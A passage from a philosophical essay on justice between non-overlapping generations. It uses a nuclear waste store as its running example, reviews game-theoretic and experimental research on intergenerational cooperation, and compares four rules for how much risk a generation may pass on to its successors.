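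According to Gentile and Sacconi, past members of this community act through the laws and institutions they left, and present members make the decisions. Future members cannot act, but they provide a standard by which the living should judge and justify what they do. The builders would therefore have to justify the waste store to the villagers even if they gained nothing from the villagers and the chance of a leak were small. That brings Andina close to Hansson's demand that a risk be acceptable from the position of each person exposed to it. But belonging to the same political community does not settle what justification would be sufficient, or how large a risk the builders could justify.

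## Whether the chain holds when defectors cannot be punished by their victims

About twelve generations separate the reactors' builders from the villagers of the year 300. Suppose each generation has to guard the waste store, repair it and hand on the records. If each has a 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all twelve do is only about 54 percent. The villagers cannot punish a generation that neglects the store, so their safety depends on whatever else makes people keep a rule they would gain by breaking.

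Game theorists and biologists study this problem with models, which can show whether people with certain aims would keep a rule. Economists and psychologists study it with experiments, which can show what a particular group did in a simple situation. Neither method can show that the rule is fair, since families may keep up an unjust feud for generations, and a fair tax is still fair if half the country evades it. But the evidence does matter to the builders' defence, because if they justify the store by saying that later generations will look after it, they need some reason to expect that.

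### Heath's overlapping generations

David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest, thought that overlap between generations could link people who are never alive together. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates this with a woman who wants her daughter to look after her in old age. The daughter will later need care from a nephew who is not yet born, and he will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If the woman doesn't set that money aside for him, the daughter will save her own money for her old age instead of spending it on her mother. As long as the woman's care would cost more than £10,000, she loses by spending the £10,000 herself, even if she dies before the nephew is born.

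Heath's *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) turned this idea into a repeated game. In Arrhenius's simplified version, people live for eighty years and one person is born every twenty years, so four people are alive at any time. In each twenty-year period, everyone chooses whether to cooperate. If x people cooperate, each of them gets a payoff of 2x and each defector gets 2x + 3, so everyone gets 3 if nobody cooperates. Someone who switches from cooperating to defecting therefore gains 1 in that period and lowers everyone else's payoff by 2.

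Suppose people follow a "trigger strategy" in which they cooperate in the first three periods of their lives and defect in the last, when nobody could punish them. If anyone defects earlier, everyone stops cooperating for good.

| A person's situation | Payoffs in the four periods of life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the strategy | 6, 6, 6, 9 | 27 |
| She defects in her first period | 7, 3, 3, 3 | 16 |
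| She is born after someone else has defected early | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

The players in this game don't care about one another. The young support the old because a generation that doesn't support its elders won't be supported in its own old age. In a later article, *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath (2025) describes this as indirect reciprocity and as a version of the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory. Roughly, the theorem is that people who expect to keep interacting can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it.

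The threat of punishment can hold the chain together by deterring early defection, but carrying it out would be unjust, because nobody could justify the punishment to the people it falls on. In the table, the people who suffer most are those born after the defection, who did nothing wrong and end up with less than the defector.

### Threats from people not yet born

Heath argued that every generation has an effective threat of this kind against all earlier ones, even distant ones. Suppose the four people share a cornfield. They can use a fertiliser that raises the first harvest by half but destroys the soil four periods later. In the fifth period there will be nothing to gain from cooperating, so in the fourth nobody fears losing cooperation and everyone defects. People in the third period foresee this and defect too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies all the way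 back to the first period. The people who planned to use the fertiliser therefore lose cooperation immediately and get 3 each. They would have done better by committing not to use it.

Arrhenius doubts that backward induction is reliable, since it leads to absurd results in other puzzles. His more damaging objection is that the threat works only against total ruin. If the soil recovers after one period, the youngest person alive just before the bad period gets 22 over her lifetime by continuing to cooperate and at most 14 by defecting. She has no reason to carry out the threat, so the people who used the fertiliser go unpunished. Their successors could do the same whenever the soil recovers.

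Permanent damage may also go unpunished. The first generation could reduce the gains from cooperation until people get only slightly more than the 3 they would get without it, and the next generation would still do better to cooperate. The first generation could also make life without cooperation worse, for example by emptying the rivers of fish. The next generation would then have to cooperate to survive, however poor the field had become.

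Heath accepts that self-interest alone leaves many such outcomes possible. To choose among them, he adds a hypothetical bargain between generations that would share the gains roughly equally. Arrhenius replies that if the bargain decides what is acceptable, the appeal to self-interest adds nothing. This seems right, because people who will gain from cooperating even on bad terms can't credibly threaten to refuse, though they can complain about the terms.

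The threat is even weaker against a risk than against the certain harms in these examples. Suppose the fertiliser might destroy the soil, but nobody will know until the fifth period begins. Consider a person in the fourth period who has one more period to live. If she cooperates, she gets 6 now and then either 9 or 3, depending on whether the soil survives. If she defects, she gets 7 now and 3 later. Cooperating is better for her unless the chance of ruin is more than five in six, and younger people, who have more to lose, would defect only at an even higher chance. The first generation could therefore impose an 80 percent chance of ruin on its successors and still keep everyone's cooperation. The waste store's 5 percent chance of a leak is far below that.

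### When it pays to continue

A simple condition describes the basic incentive in an ascending chain, such as a pension scheme. A worker pays a cost c now and hopes to receive a benefit b later. Let p be the probability that the chain ends before she is repaid, so that her expected benefit is (1 − p)b. Let δ be the value she puts on a later benefit compared with the same benefit today. If she would receive nothing after defecting, it is worth paying when

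δ(1 − p)b ≥ c.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 1, b is 1.2 and δ is 0.9. A benefit that is certain to arrive is then worth 1.08 today, and the condition fails once p exceeds about 7.4 percent. The margin can be narrow. If b fell to 1.1, the benefit would be worth 0.99 today, and the worker would do better to keep her money even if the chain were certain to continue. If repayment takes thirty years, a δ of 0.9 implies a discount rate of only about 0.35 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, δ would be about 0.74, and the benefit would have to be at least 1.35 times the cost.

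Bognár (2024), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, builds a model based on indirect reciprocity in which outside changes, such as a shift in population, can make cooperation break down. A shrinking workforce, for example, would reduce b in the condition above. Bognár concludes that principles of justice between age groups must take the stability of cooperation into account. This has some merit, because a principle that destroys a pension scheme leaves nobody with a fair pension. But stability is at most one requirement among others, and a scheme could be very stable because its victims cannot leave it.

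The probability p also depends partly on what people expect of one another, so a chain can break because people think it will. Heath observed in 1997 that Canada's baby boomers had paid so little into the national pension plan that it would need an enormous transfer from younger workers. Many boomers expected those workers to refuse, which gave the boomers a reason to want to leave the plan themselves.

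If everyone knew which generation would be the last, the whole chain could unravel by backward induction, because the last workers would have no successors to repay them. An uncertain end threatens the chain less. Heath points out that discounting can represent uncertainty about when a game will end, and that his results therefore need not depend on an infinite line of generations. Human extinction counts in the condition only as a missed repayment, as does the bankruptcy of a pension fund.

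A descending chain cannot meet the condition in the same way. By the time Ben decides whether to clear his stretch of the river for Carla, he may already have everything he will get from Anna. In that case, he would lose c by clearing it and gain nothing more, so b is zero and the condition fails even if the chain is certain to continue.

Anna can change this by threatening to stop clearing her own stretch if Ben neglects Carla, but only while she is alive and still has something to withhold. McCormick likewise objected that descending reciprocity lacks an enforcer who outlives the gift. The people who gave the builders sewers and vaccines cannot take them back if the builders dig a shallow store. Self-interest can therefore support pensions, at least under favourable conditions, but it gives much less support to a chain that would protect the villagers.

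### Passing help forward in evolutionary models

People may also pass help on out of habit or gratitude, without calculating what they will get. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether such habits would spread. Biologists call it "generalised reciprocity" when people treat their next partner as their last partner treated them. They usually reserve "indirect reciprocity" for helping people who are known to have helped others, which is narrower than philosophers' use of the term.

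In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) model a population whose members meet repeatedly in random pairs. A person who helps bears a cost c and gives the other a benefit b. Passing help forward can sustain full cooperation only if the chance that a given pair meets again is greater than c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.2, that chance must be above 83 percent. The same threshold applies to direct reciprocity, and it closely resembles the condition for the worker, with the chance of meeting again in place of δ(1 − p).

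Generalised reciprocity is far more fragile than direct reciprocity. People have to forgive some bad turns, because otherwise a single mistake could set off a long series of refusals. According to the model's formulas, if fifty people meet indefinitely and the benefit is five times the cost, people who reciprocate directly can forgive up to 80 percent of defections without giving anyone a reason to defect. People who pass on the treatment they received can forgive only about 7.5 percent. In a large group, a bad turn passes from stranger to stranger and takes a long time to reach the person who started it, if it ever does.

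Pal and colleagues also simulated what happens when people imitate others who do well. With generalised reciprocity, the most successful strategies almost always defected, even where cooperation was possible. When people tried new strategies more often, stable cooperation did emerge, but through direct reciprocity. *Upstream Reciprocity and the Evolution of Gratitude* (Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch, 2007) had reached a similar conclusion. In its model, passing help forward does not evolve on its own, but it can when it is combined with direct reciprocity or when people interact mainly with their neighbours.

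The prospects look worse for generations that don't overlap. In these models, people who harm others might eventually suffer for it, but a leak in year 300 cannot hurt the builders. However, the simulations assume that people copy whoever earns the most. Children often learn restraint from parents, schools and religions without comparing anyone's payoffs, so restraint could survive in ways the models leave out.

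Reputation might partly replace punishment by victims. *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation* (2013) describes opportunists who cooperate except on the rare occasions when they can defect without consequences. Their success creates more such occasions, which attract more opportunists, until cooperation collapses. A badly built waste store is close to a perfect opportunity of this kind. In the model, cooperation survives if children inherit their parents' reputations, because others then refuse to trust the children of a successful cheat. But the people of the year 300 may well be the builders' descendants, so an inherited bad reputation would punish the leak's victims for what their ancestors did.

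Even a very limited record of bad conduct can support some cooperation. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who each play once when young and once when old, and only the next partner learns whether a player exploited someone honest. Fear of this stigma can keep some selfish young people from defecting. But if the gains from cheating are large, adding honest people can reduce cooperation, because it gives cheats more people to exploit. Randomly clearing bad records doesn't help in this model. Stigma can deter defection only if the next partner finds out what happened, but a shallow store may look exactly like a deep one from above ground, and the builders could be dead before anyone discovers the difference.

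### Hauser's game with a resource that can run out

People who cared only about themselves would take all they could from a resource if nobody could make them preserve it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014) with groups of five strangers, called generations. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

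The researchers started twenty pools, with 480 participants in all. About 68 percent of participants took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only 4 were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. Most people held back for strangers who could neither repay nor punish them, but a minority took enough to ruin the pool.

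In a second version, 370 participants voted on how much everyone would take, and each member received the median of their group's five votes. Every group preserved its pool, even though a selfish voter would still have chosen 20 units because the group gained nothing by leaving the pool intact.

A simplified calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose everyone wants to take either 10 units or 20, and 68 percent want 10. Without a vote, one person who takes 20 pushes the total over 50, so all five must choose 10, which happens about 15 percent of the time. With a vote, only three of the five need to choose 10, and the chance of that is about 81 percent. The rest of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. Under voting, 88 percent of participants chose 10 or less, which would raise the chance of a restrained majority to almost 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people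 are more willing to sacrifice when they know nobody in their group can take advantage of it.

Voting reliably preserved the pool only when it bound everyone. In another version, a vote among three members of each group bound only those three, and the other two could take what they liked. The researchers then simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from the participants' decisions. After fifteen generations, 84 percent of the pools survived under full voting and only 1.5 percent under partial voting. The researchers compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which bound only some countries. In data from 128 countries, they also found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but this is a correlation, and democracies differ from other states in many ways besides voting.

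In the simplified calculation, voting helps because most participants were already willing to hold back, but it gives later people no power. The kind of vote also matters. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which electing representatives to decide for the group led to less cooperation.

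### Conflict within a generation

A more recent experiment suggests that conflict among contemporaries, rather than indifference to successors, was the main obstacle in Hauser's game. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, compared generations of one person with generations of three. Each generation could take up to 60 units, and the resource was renewed if that generation took no more than 30. Participants stated what they would do in the first, middle and last of the game's five generations, and the researchers then assigned them a position at random.

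Of the 137 people who decided alone, 97.8 percent took no more than half of what they could in the first generation. Among the 123 who shared the decision with two others, only 69.9 percent did. At these average rates, the resource would last 4.7 generations with people deciding alone and 1.7 with groups of three. In simulations using the amounts people actually chose, the resource lasted somewhat longer than 1.7 generations with groups of three, because some members took much less than their share and made up for greedier ones.

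Most of the restraint in this experiment did not depend on having benefited from earlier restraint. Participants in the first generation had no predecessors to be grateful to, while those in the middle generations had a full resource because others had held back. If descending reciprocity were the main motive, the middle generations should have cooperated noticeably more. Among single deciders, they cooperated slightly less, at 96.4 percent, though nearly everyone who decided alone in the first generation had also cooperated, which left little room for gratitude to raise the rate. In the groups of three, cooperation rose to 76.4 percent in the middle generations, but this may be because people whose predecessors had cooperated expected their partners to cooperate too.

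This is partly encouraging for the villagers, since people seem willing to protect successors without being paid or threatened. But the builders are a large society, not one person. A minister who knows that the next government may cut the maintenance budget has less reason to spend money on a deep store, just as a participant who expects the other two to overextract has less reason to hold back.

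Contemporaries can put pressure on one another even if later people can't. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) had groups decide whether to pay for a good that would benefit only later groups. Without punishment, contributions seldom reached the required level. When members could punish others in their own group, cooperation with later groups improved, but only partly. Praise may also help. According to *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost for current others*, people who sacrifice for later generations gain a good reputation even when doing so leaves their contemporaries worse off. So the villagers may not need to punish the builders themselves if enough of the builders' neighbours are willing to.

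Self-interest can also encourage restraint when people might benefit from it later, though the builders have no such stake in the year 300. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave participants a 50 percent chance of receiving the resource themselves in the next generation. This increased cooperation, except when participants heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the sounds made participants feel part of a larger group, in which they were less likely to benefit later.

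### An unknown limit

In most of these games, people know exactly what their choice will do to whoever comes next. Hauser's participants did not know whether there would be another group, but they knew that taking more than 50 units would leave it with nothing. By contrast, the builders of the store do not know whether it will harm later generations, though those generations will very probably exist.

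Balmford and colleagues studied something closer to a risk imposition. Their version of the game had 415 decision-makers, recruited online and paid 5 cents for each unit they took, up to a dollar. Groups of five shared 100 units, and the pool refilled if they took no more than 40. Some groups knew this limit, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Uncertainty about the limit reduced cooperation only slightly, if at all. Whether or not they knew the limit, groups often exhausted the pool without voting and usually preserved it with voting.

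This result supports Hauser's finding about voting, but it is weaker evidence of caution than it might seem. The real limit was 40 units, even for the groups that didn't know it. A group that voted to take 8 units each therefore preserved the pool, but its members didn't know that it would survive. Only a group that took 6 each or less could be sure of leaving its successors a full pool. Both count as successes in the experiment, but the first group imposed a risk and was lucky. For the same reason, a generation's safe record does not prove that it treated its successors fairly. The participants also weren't given probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how they would weigh a known risk of 5 percent. Nor does it show how they would treat more serious harms, since losing a dollar is very different from drinking poisoned water.

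### Whether people pass on the treatment they received

Psychologists have also studied descending reciprocity more directly. In *A Golden Rule over Time* (2002), Kimberly Wade-Benzoni found that people tend to treat their successors as their predecessors treated them. Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) found that reflecting on the sacrifices of past generations increases people's sense of obligation to future ones. Both results suggest that the idea behind Gosseries's justificatory maxim influences people. But feeling an obligation is easier than making a sacrifice, and the feeling could be misplaced.

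People also tend to pass on bad treatment they have received. In *Paying It Forward* (2014), Kurt Gray, Adrian Ward and Michael Norton had participants divide money or work with a new person after someone else had treated them greedily, equally or generously. Participants passed on greed more than generosity.

This imbalance could matter a great deal over a long chain. As an invented example, suppose 80 percent of people who are treated greedily pass the greed on, but only 60 percent of people who are treated generously pass the generosity on. If the first person is generous, the second has a 60 percent chance of being generous. That chance falls to 44 percent for the third person and 38 percent for the fourth, then settles at about a third. By the sixth person, it hardly matters whether the first was generous or greedy, so a gift passed on in this way would have almost no influence on people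 twelve generations later.

Public memory could make the chain less fragile. If people respond to sacrifices made long ago, as the participants who reflected on past generations did, they may act well even if the generation just before them didn't. A town whose last council let the waste store decay might still repair it because its schools teach children about the people who built it carefully. Memory would give little protection against a danger that began with carelessness, because there would be no such care to remember.

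### Successors who belong to another group

The villagers may live across a border from the builders, and people may be less willing to protect successors they regard as outsiders. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Intergenerational Intergroup Cooperation*. Each participant chose between 3,600 and 2,700 points, and taking the larger amount reduced both of the next player's options by 900 points. The reduction was certain, so neither experiment involved a risk.

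In the first experiment, the researchers divided 1,393 people into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. One in ten received a bonus based on their choice. The second experiment asked 1,781 Japanese participants to imagine playing the same game, with no money at stake.

| Next player | First experiment: chose the smaller amount | Second experiment: chose the smaller amount |
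|---|---|---|
| From the participant's own group | 58% | 54% (Japanese) |
| Group unknown | 49% | 42% |
| From the other group | 41% | 27% (Chinese) |

Later players could return nothing, so participants can't have favoured their own group because they expected its members to notice and return their help, as people often do among contemporaries. In both experiments, participants felt more responsible for future members of their own group, and this accounted for much of the difference between the groups. That difference was larger in the second experiment, although the second experiment is weaker evidence of what people would do with real money. People were also less generous to outsiders than to players about whom they knew nothing, a pattern the researchers note is rare in games between contemporaries.

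Imada and colleagues suggest that sustainability campaigns should emphasise the future of people's own communities, and that drawing attention to threatened places abroad might backfire. Following this advice might increase support for a safer store if the villagers are fellow citizens. It would not help villagers abroad, and appealing to group loyalty might make people less concerned about them.

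Voting could make matters worse for those villagers. If five people each had a 27 percent chance of choosing the smaller amount, a majority would choose it only about 12 percent of the time. Hauser's voters preserved the pool because most of them wanted to. Among people who cared less about their successors, a binding vote would overrule the few who wanted to hold back.

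## How much risk may be passed on

The substantive maxim, as Gosseries states it, requires a generation to leave at least as much as it inherited, but it does not cover the chance that later people will lose what they inherit. Suppose a generation inherits a basket worth 100, with a 1 percent chance of total loss. It develops a technology that raises the basket's value to 150 and the chance of total loss to 10 percent. Its successors will probably be richer than it was, but they are also ten times as likely to end up with nothing.

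At least four rules could settle whether the generation may do this:

1. The expected value of the basket must not fall.
2. Nobody may pass on a greater risk than they inherited.
3. Anyone who adds to a risk must give the people who bear it a matching benefit, and must protect that benefit so that it survives if the harm occurs.
4. A generation may impose only the risks that it would have wanted earlier generations to impose.

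The first two are constructions that extend Gosseries's maxim from capital to risk. The third is also a construction, although *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics* (Ekeli 2004) proposes a related norm. The fourth takes a condition that Rawls published for savings and applies it to risk.

### Expected value

The inherited basket has an expected value of 99, because it is worth 100 with a probability of 0.99 and nothing otherwise. The new basket is worth 150 with a probability of 0.9, so its expected value is 135 and the first rule permits the technology. Under this rule, the generation could even spend 40 of the 150 on itself, since a basket of 110 with a 10 percent chance of loss still has an expected value of 99. Its successors would then get 10 extra units if the basket survived, but the chance of ruin would rise from 1 to 10 percent.

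The calculation also doesn't show who loses. If a tenth of the successors were certain to inherit nothing and the rest received their full shares of the 150, the total would again be 135. Hansson rejects this summing across people.

A less obvious problem appears over several generations. Suppose the technology brings its gain only once but the danger remains, so that each later generation inherits 150 and passes on 150 with a 10 percent chance of loss. Each complies with the rule, since none lowers the expected value of what it received. But from the first generation's position, the prospects get steadily worse with each generation.

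| Generations later | Expected value without the technology | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 135 |
| 4 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 95 | 89 |
| 10 | 90 | 52 |

The next four generations gain in expectation, and everyone after them loses. A defender could require the first generation to consider the whole future instead of only the next step. That would help here, but not if the technology increased the basket by half in every generation. The basket would probably be lost within ten generations, but its expected value would still be about 2,000 because it would be so large if it survived.

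### A ceiling and its ratchet

The second rule forbids the technology, however large the gain, because a 10 percent risk is higher than a 1 percent risk. This protects the successors better than expected value does, but it is rigid. A generation that inherited a 1 percent risk could not accept 1.1 percent even if doing so would end malaria. The rule also does not govern the size of the basket. A generation that squandered 40 units and passed on 60 with a 1 percent chance of loss would comply, so the ceiling can only supplement the substantive maxim.

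The ceiling also has to cover the total danger to the people exposed, so anyone who wants to add a new source of danger must first reduce an old one. If the ceiling applied to each source separately, every generation could add a new 1 percent risk to the old ones. After ten generations the total would be nearly 10 percent, and the basket would have had only a 58 percent chance of lasting that long.

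Even then, inherited risk is a bad limit. If ten generations each run a 1 percent risk of losing the basket, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.90. At 10 percent each, the chance is 0.35. If the first generation breaks the rule by moving from 1 percent to 10, the second inherits 10 percent and may pass on 10 percent, and so may every generation after it. If they all do, the basket will probably be lost even though nine of the ten generations followed the rule. A later generation may lower the risk, which lowers the limit for everyone after it, but the rule doesn't require any generation to do so. The same arithmetic applies to any danger that people renew many times, such as successive releases of powerful AI systems.

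Karnein describes a similar problem in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*. Generation A destroys 20 percent of the world and leaves the rest to B. If reciprocity means that each generation should treat its successors as its predecessors treated it, it seems that B may destroy 20 percent of what remains. If every generation does the same, about 11 percent of the world is left after ten generations. If B must instead pass on the world as it found it, the destruction stops. But Karnein argues that B's duty then comes from an idea of preservation that is independent of reciprocity, because A did deplete the world it left to B.

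One could fix the ceiling permanently at the original 1 percent, but the second generation would then have to give up something to undo the first one's violation. In discussing Lockean property theories, Gosseries asks why the living should make up for damage that earlier people caused, since the living are no more responsible for it than their successors are. This objection is reasonable for lost capital but weaker for a continuing danger, at least when the danger is easy to reduce. Lowering the risk from 10 percent back to 1 would spare the next generation an expected loss of 13.5 units. If the second generation must give up 2 units to do this, its innocence is a weak reason not to.

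### A benefit that survives the loss

Carla could reasonably ask Ben for more than he already owed her before he endangered her well, because owing people something does not entitle you to put them at risk. The third rule builds on this and also requires that the extra benefit remain if the harm occurs.

The basket of 150 fails this test. The additional 50 units are meant to compensate the successors for the extra danger, but they are in the same basket and would be lost exactly when the successors need them. The generation could meet the rule by putting 100 units out of the technology's reach and exposing only the other 50. Its successors would then have 150 units with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. They would never have less than the generation itself inherited, and the expected value would rise to 145.

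A reserve that only matches the expected loss would be too small. The extra 9 percentage points of risk to a basket of 100 units amount to an expected loss of 9 units, but successors who lost the whole basket would have only the 9 units in reserve to live on. They would be in much the same position as Jeb, the farmer who lost an arm to falling debris and was told that he had already received his 50 cents.

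Ekeli's version, the "risk norm", applies when scientifically based scenarios indicate that an activity threatens future people's ability to meet their physiological needs. The people responsible should then abstain from the activity or regulate it by making the harm less likely, setting aside resources to deal with it, or both. The resources may include knowledge, such as a method for cleaning contaminated groundwater. The norm is more lenient than the third rule because reducing the probability of harm may be enough without setting aside resources. It is also only a presumption, which Ekeli allows might sometimes be outweighed by the basic needs of the living, partly because nobody else can meet those needs, whereas several later generations can help to meet future ones.

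He sees two problems with compensating later people. It is unclear how far manufactured goods can replace resources such as clean water, and later people cannot agree in advance to a level of compensation. The second problem affects all four rules, but the first mainly limits when anyone can satisfy the third. If the waste store leaked, a fund could pay for a new well, but it could do little if the leak ruined every source of water in the region.

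### What a generation would have wanted

The people who choose Rawls's savings principle do not know which generation they belong to, but they know that they all belong to the same one. Their predecessors have either saved for them or not, and nothing they decide now can change that. If they care only about themselves, it is unclear why they should agree to save anything.

In 1971 Rawls assumed that the parties care about their descendants, but he later withdrew this assumption. In his 1993 work, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties must choose a principle subject to the condition that "they must want all previous generations to have ...". A person who would like to save nothing must then accept that her predecessors saved nothing either. The request posted in Gosseries's mountain hut, that guests leave it as clean as they would have liked to find it, expresses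 much the same idea.

Suppose people choose a policy on risk in this way, and each is equally likely to belong to any of the next ten generations. A chooser has about a 95 percent chance of inheriting an intact basket if every generation runs a 1 percent risk, but only about a 59 percent chance if the risk is 10 percent. Someone who cared only about average wealth might still accept the larger risk if the gains kept growing. Rawls's own principle suggests rejecting it, because the principle's purpose is to establish and preserve just institutions, not to make people as rich as possible.

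He distinguishes two stages. While a society is too poor to sustain just institutions, each generation has to save. Once the institutions are secure, each generation need only preserve them and leave roughly what it received. The answer for the basket therefore depends on how well off the generation is. People in a poor country with fragile courts and hospitals might reasonably wish that their grandparents had accepted some industrial danger to make the country richer. Once institutions are secure, justice does not require an extra 50 units, and a 10 percent chance of total loss threatens the institutions that the generation has to preserve. On this reading, the fourth rule forbids the technology in a rich society and might allow a less extreme version in a poor one.

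The question also has to be asked before anyone knows the result. A person who inherits 150 can truthfully say she is glad her predecessors took the risk. The people who would disagree either inherited nothing or were never born because the danger killed their would-be ancestors. If each generation judged past risks only by its own satisfaction with the outcome, it would approve of every gamble that had not yet failed.

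The fourth rule avoids the ratchet because it depends on what people would have wanted, not on what they received. A generation that inherits a 10 percent risk would presumably have wanted its predecessors to reduce it, so it should do so itself. Karnein objects that the rule must refer to what people would *reasonably* have wanted, because a greedy generation might wish that its parents had starved themselves for its benefit. She argues that one can then apply this standard of reasonableness directly to what later people may expect from the living, so asking what earlier generations should have done adds nothing. This is a serious objection to calling the rule reciprocal, but less of an objection to using it, because imagining oneself on the receiving end can still be a good way to find out what is reasonable.

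The four rules differ most clearly when the basket's size and risk both change. In the table, the generation inherited 100 with a 1 percent chance of total loss and already has secure institutions.

| What the generation passes on | Expected value | Expected-value rule | Inherited ceiling | Protected benefit | Rawlsian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, with a 10% chance of total loss | 135 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
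| 110, with a 10% chance of total loss | 99 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| 100 in safety, and 50 with a 10% chance of loss | 145 | Permits | Permits only if partial losses don't count | Permits | Permits |
| 60, with a 1% chance of total loss | 59.4 | Forbids | Permits | Permits, as nobody has added a risk | Forbids |

### The rules for nuclear waste

Governments have already had to choose rules for burying waste that outlasts them. Their choices show what negotiators and regulators were willing to write down, though they don't prove what is fair. The main treaty is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*, which also covers other radioactive waste. A conference under the agency adopted it in September 1997, and it came into force in June 2001.

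One aim of the *Joint Convention* is to meet the needs of the present generation without compromising the ability of later ones to meet theirs. It also requires countries to strive to avoid actions whose reasonably predictable impacts on future generations are greater than those they permit for the current generation.

None of the four rules has quite this form. The treaty compares the risk to later people with the risk living people allow for themselves, not with the risk they inherited. One practical advantage is that a government that wants to relax the limit for people in the year 300 has to relax it for its own voters too. But the comparison leaves out benefits. The waste store is equally likely to leak in every decade, so the villagers of the year 300 face no greater danger than the builders' neighbours did. However, the neighbours also had fifty years of cheap electricity, which Hansson's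 criterion would take into account.

American regulators set limits further into the future but were less consistent. For the planned nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2008 standards limited the radiation dose to a highly exposed local resident to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. The agency's original 2001 standards had set no dose limit after 10,000 years. A federal court rejected that cut-off in 2004 because the law required the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no scientific reason for it.

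The later limit is nearly seven times the earlier one. If the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, as is usually assumed, the yearly chance of a fatal cancer goes from roughly 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 20,000. Both limits are small compared with the 300 millirem or so that the average American gets from natural radiation each year. The agency defended the difference mainly by arguing that projections become much less certain over such long periods. This is not a very convincing argument that the difference is fair, since 100 millirem does the same damage however hard it was to predict. Still, 100 millirem is also the general American limit for public exposure from licensed nuclear facilities. Whether the Yucca Mountain standard treats later people worse than the living therefore depends on whether one compares them with people near a repository today or with the general public.

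### When nobody knows the odds

People who create long-lived dangers seldom have exact probabilities like those in the basket example. Ekeli distinguishes three situations. Under risk, people know what could go wrong and how likely it is. Under uncertainty, they know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Under ignorance, they do not even know what could happen.

Ekeli holds that people are responsible only for harms they could have foreseen. Unavoidable ignorance excuses them, but uncertainty does not. Somebody who speeds past a school cannot say how likely an accident is, but she knows one is possible, and she is reckless whether or not she hits a child. Ekeli also thinks the timing of the harm does not matter, so storing nuclear waste unsafely is equally wrong whether the damage comes within ten years or after several thousand.

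People know very little about how anyone will live in the distant future. Fossil fuels, for example, may be almost worthless by then. Ekeli therefore limits the duty to the needs he thinks can be foreseen. Later people will have bodies like ours, so they will need food, water, air and an environment that does not give them deadly diseases. This duty would protect the villagers' wells but not their incomes, so it is much narrower than the substantive maxim, which covers the whole basket.

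Nobody knows whether later generations will invent ways to deal with whatever we leave them. Some people reply that they will, which Ekeli calls an argument from ignorance. Large inventions usually need governments to pay for research that markets do not reward. The builders could strengthen their case by funding that research themselves, which his norm allows.

Two of the four rules are much harder to apply when the odds are unknown, because expected values and ceilings both require a probability. If experts put the technology's probability of causing harm anywhere between 0.5 and 10 percent, we can't tell whether a 1 percent ceiling forbids it. The protected-benefit rule is easier to apply because it depends mainly on what people will have left if the harm happens, which we can often work out without knowing how likely the harm is.

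Ekeli considers three ways to act when scientists disagree. Governments can wait for better evidence, but irreversible damage may come first. They can assume the worst, but then the most pessimistic forecast overrides every other interest, including large benefits. Or they can put the question to a forum of experts and the people affected. He finds the third attractive, provided that someone represents future generations. But a representative would need to know which generations to speak for. In an example he takes from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, burning carbon freely benefits people for two hundred years and then devastates those who come later.

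### People who would not otherwise exist

Many of the villagers of the year 300 would not have existed without the reactors, and this non-identity problem affects the four rules unequally.

Expected value and the ceiling are largely unaffected, because they compare baskets and dangers rather than the fates of particular people. The protected-benefit rule is more vulnerable, because it requires a benefit to the people who bear the risk, and the builders could claim that existence was enough of a benefit.

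Karnein uses a well-known example to show that this reasoning goes wrong. Someone plants a bomb under a kindergarten, set to explode in six years and kill five-year-olds who have not yet been conceived. In her variation, the bomber is a fertility doctor. Because the doctor is away planting the bomb, an assistant uses the wrong embryos, and the four children who later die would never have existed if she had been at work. It is absurd to say that she did them no injustice. Karnein concludes that each child has a right, as a person, not to be killed by a deliberately planted bomb, whoever that child turns out to be. Karnein also thinks the bomber wrongs everyone who might be in the building even if the bomb fails to go off, so imposing the risk is itself a wrong.

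The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more general reply, the threshold conception of harm. On the ordinary conception, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the threshold conception, an act can also harm her by causing her to exist, or to live, below a level she ought to have, so no comparison with non-existence is needed. A villager with poisoned water has a complaint because people should have safe water, even if she would not have been born without the reactors.

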